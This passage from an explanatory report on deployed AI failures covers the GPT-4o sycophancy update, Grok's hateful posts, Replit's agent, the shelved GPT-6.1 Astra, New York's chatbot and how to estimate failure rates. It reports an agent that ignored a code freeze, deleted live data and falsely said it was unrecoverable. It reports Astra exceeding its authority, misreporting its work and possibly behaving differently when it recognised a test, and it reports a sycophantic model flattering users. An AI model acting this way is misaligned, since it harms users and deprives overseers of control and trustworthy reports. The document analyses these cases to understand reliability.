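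The amount of distribution shift also explains the losses poorly. By MAUVE, prompts from different groups were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate between groups was almost twice as high. Repetition may account for some of this. High-volume users often sent the same template with a new message filled in, and a home model trained on many versions of a template learns what kind of reply is expected. The researchers removed identical prompts, but near-copies could have remained. Still, templates are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the loss rate varied little between pairs of groups (a standard deviation of 4 points), even though low-volume users wrote much more varied prompts. Language may explain some of the gap between places, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French, although the researchers had restricted the data to English.

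LENS is most relevant to a small model fine-tuned on a narrow set of requests. If the hospital trained one on prompts from senior cardiologists, junior doctors in another department would probably get answers that suited them less well. The researchers did not test the obvious remedy of mixing prompts from many groups. They also did not measure how often the OpenAI models in the log gave users poor answers, since they used those answers only as training material. The results therefore provide little evidence about the leading assistants of 2026, whose developers can use far more varied prompts.

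### Failures after a developer's own change

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT to make better use of user feedback, remembered details about users and newer data. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rewards used in reinforcement learning probably made the updated model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

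A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while user ratings favour the flattering one by 0.5. If the main reward has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

$$w\cdot 1-(1-w)\cdot 0.5=1.5w-0.5$$

At w = 0.5 the lead is 0.25. A change that lowers w to 0.4 leaves a lead of 0.10, so testing that change alone reveals nothing alarming. A second change of the same size lowers w to 0.3 and the lead to −0.05, so training now favours flattery.

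Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up ratings. People who enjoy flattery give it good ratings, so this trial had the same weakness as the new reward and was badly suited to finding the problem. The automatic tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

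OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. Training had produced a sycophantic model even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy, which Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

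The second case involves instructions instead of training. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on the evening of 7 July reactivated obsolete instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI looked for the lines responsible by running "ablations", removing parts of a system and observing the effect. It blamed lines that told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

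None of those lines was an instruction to write antisemitic replies, but a reply that matches the tone of hateful posts will be hateful too. This is a side effect like those in the steering experiments, with far worse consequences than an unrequested change in formality. Geng and colleagues tested conflicts between developer and user, whereas here the developer's own instructions conflicted with each other. xAI removed the obsolete code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

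Other explanations circulated at the time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) stressed that xAI had changed its published instructions over the 4 July weekend and told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk said Grok was too compliant with users, but manipulation by users cannot be the full explanation, since Engadget reports that some of the posts came without such prompting. The weekend change could well have contributed, because it pushed Grok in the same direction as the lines that xAI blamed. xAI had an interest in blaming old code, but experiments that remove one instruction at a time are better evidence of a cause than the order of events.

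### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Replit sells an AI agent that writes software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with it. He declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the code. According to SaaStr's account, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

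The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The Stack, a technology news site, called the affair a storm in a teacup, partly because Lemkin had believed the agent. The lasting loss was small, but such a product attracts users without technical knowledge, who have few ways to tell that the agent is wrong about backups.

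Lemkin's warnings were the only barrier between the agent and the live data, and they failed. SaaStr accepts some blame for this, since its team had never imagined that the development and live versions shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began to separate the development and live databases, improved its tools for restoring data and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

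These changes limit the damage when the model fails to follow instructions, but they do not make it better at following them. Similarly, a grammar prevents invalid JSON however likely the model was to write it. Both measures prevent only some failures. A separate database protects live data while the agent is developing an application, but a bad change can still do harm once the user publishes it. Replit's documentation warns that some database changes need careful planning to avoid losing data at that stage.

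In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

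The same model had become less likely to give up on a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it is hard to keep an agent within its limits and still have it push through obstacles. For example, a persistent agent that finds a hospital's appointment system closed may look for another way in, when the hospital may want it to stop and ask. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. If extra training for persistence caused it, this case also belongs with the GPT-4o update, because the developer would have improved one property and damaged another.

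In both cases the agent also gave a wrong account of its work. The log of an agent's actions is therefore a more reliable record than the agent's own account, and looking for a backup is more reliable than asking the agent whether one exists.

### New York's chatbot and local law

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the chatbot told employers they could take their workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants because of the source of their income. It also said that shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned them from doing so in 2020, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

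This case is the closest of the five to an unfamiliar situation, though the evidence for that is indirect. Many American cities allow shops to refuse cash, so a model that relied on general knowledge would get New York's rule wrong. That would be a small case of concept shift, because the same question has a different correct answer in New York. But this does not explain the wrong answer about tips, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them. The city had also promised that the chatbot would use official pages, so the fault may be in how the software searched those pages or in how the model used what it found. The published examples are not enough to tell which of these causes is the right one.

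The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. A tenant lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, and got a firm "no". When reporters from THE CITY (2024) and The Markup asked the same question twice in identical words, both replies were very different from the one the lawyer got. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system at the time, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than repeated runs of a fixed model would be.

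The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said that his staff would fix the problems, and one of his advisers compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that had improved after a poor start. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quoted a city spokesperson who described it as a clearly marked pilot. The city made its warnings more prominent and told visitors not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A notice on a web page doesn't affect a model's replies unless the developer also puts it in the prompt.

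A disclaimer also leaves checking to the person least able to do it. A shopkeeper asks whether he must accept cash because he does not know, and a confident wrong answer gives him no reason to look further. The city later improved some of the answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost almost $600,000. The city had removed it by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report of unlawful advice.

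### From reported cases to a failure rate

A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. Before The Markup's report, a New York official mentioned a lawsuit over wrong advice from an airline's chatbot and said "That can't happen to government". A few wrong answers in the report were enough to disprove him. One deletion also showed that Replit's product lacked a safeguard, however many customers had no problem.

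A rate needs more. If N is the number of times people use a system, f the share of uses that fail and q the share of failures that somebody notices and makes public, then

$$\text{expected number of reports}=N\,f\,q$$

Suppose a system has a million uses and five reported failures. If one failure in 100 becomes public, the failure rate is about 0.05%. If only one in 10,000 does, the rate is about 5%. The same five reports are consistent with both rates, but a hospital might accept the first for routine letters and would reject the second.

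The share q must vary widely between kinds of failure. Grok's posts were public and shocking, so somebody was bound to notice them, but a letter that omits a drug looks like any other letter. Even operators can be slow to notice a serious failure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI learned of it only a week later. The share also depends on who is affected, since Lemkin had a large audience for his complaint and most customers do not.

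The five cases lack different parts of the calculation:

| Case | Known scale | Also needed for a rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Share of sycophantic answers |
| Grok | 16 hours of faulty instructions | Number of offensive posts and of all posts in that time |
| Replit | One deleted database | Number of projects with an agent near live data, and number of deletions |
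| GPT-6.1 Astra | Some tests in which it exceeded its authority | Number of tests and of violations |
| New York chatbot | Several unlawful answers | Number of questions and share of wrong answers |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of ChatGPT users, which indicates how many people one update can reach, but not how many received harmful advice. For New York, even a count of the reporters' questions would not show how often ordinary users get wrong answers, because reporters look for questions that matter and that a chatbot might get wrong.

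Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit and New York cases as failures of systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments. The cases support their point that good assessments can miss serious problems. But their reliability measures compare repeated runs of the same task, so a single deletion is not enough to calculate outcome consistency.

Some figures from 2026 do have a denominator, but they don't measure how often deployed systems fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. This shows that the worry is common, but people can worry about failures they have only read about. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Such a simulation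 can cover far more work than case reports can, but OpenAI's engineers may give an agent different tasks and permissions than a hospital would.

The choice of tasks can even reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI concluded from its tests that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated security work. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that Astra's behaviour might have depended on recognising the simulation. Both findings can be correct for their own tasks, but neither measures how often the models fail for customers.

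A hospital can estimate its own rate of dangerous omissions by having specialists check a random sample of the letters its assistant writes in normal use. Suppose they check 600 letters and find no dangerous omissions. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^600, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%. The hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, provided the specialists catch every omission. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 1%.
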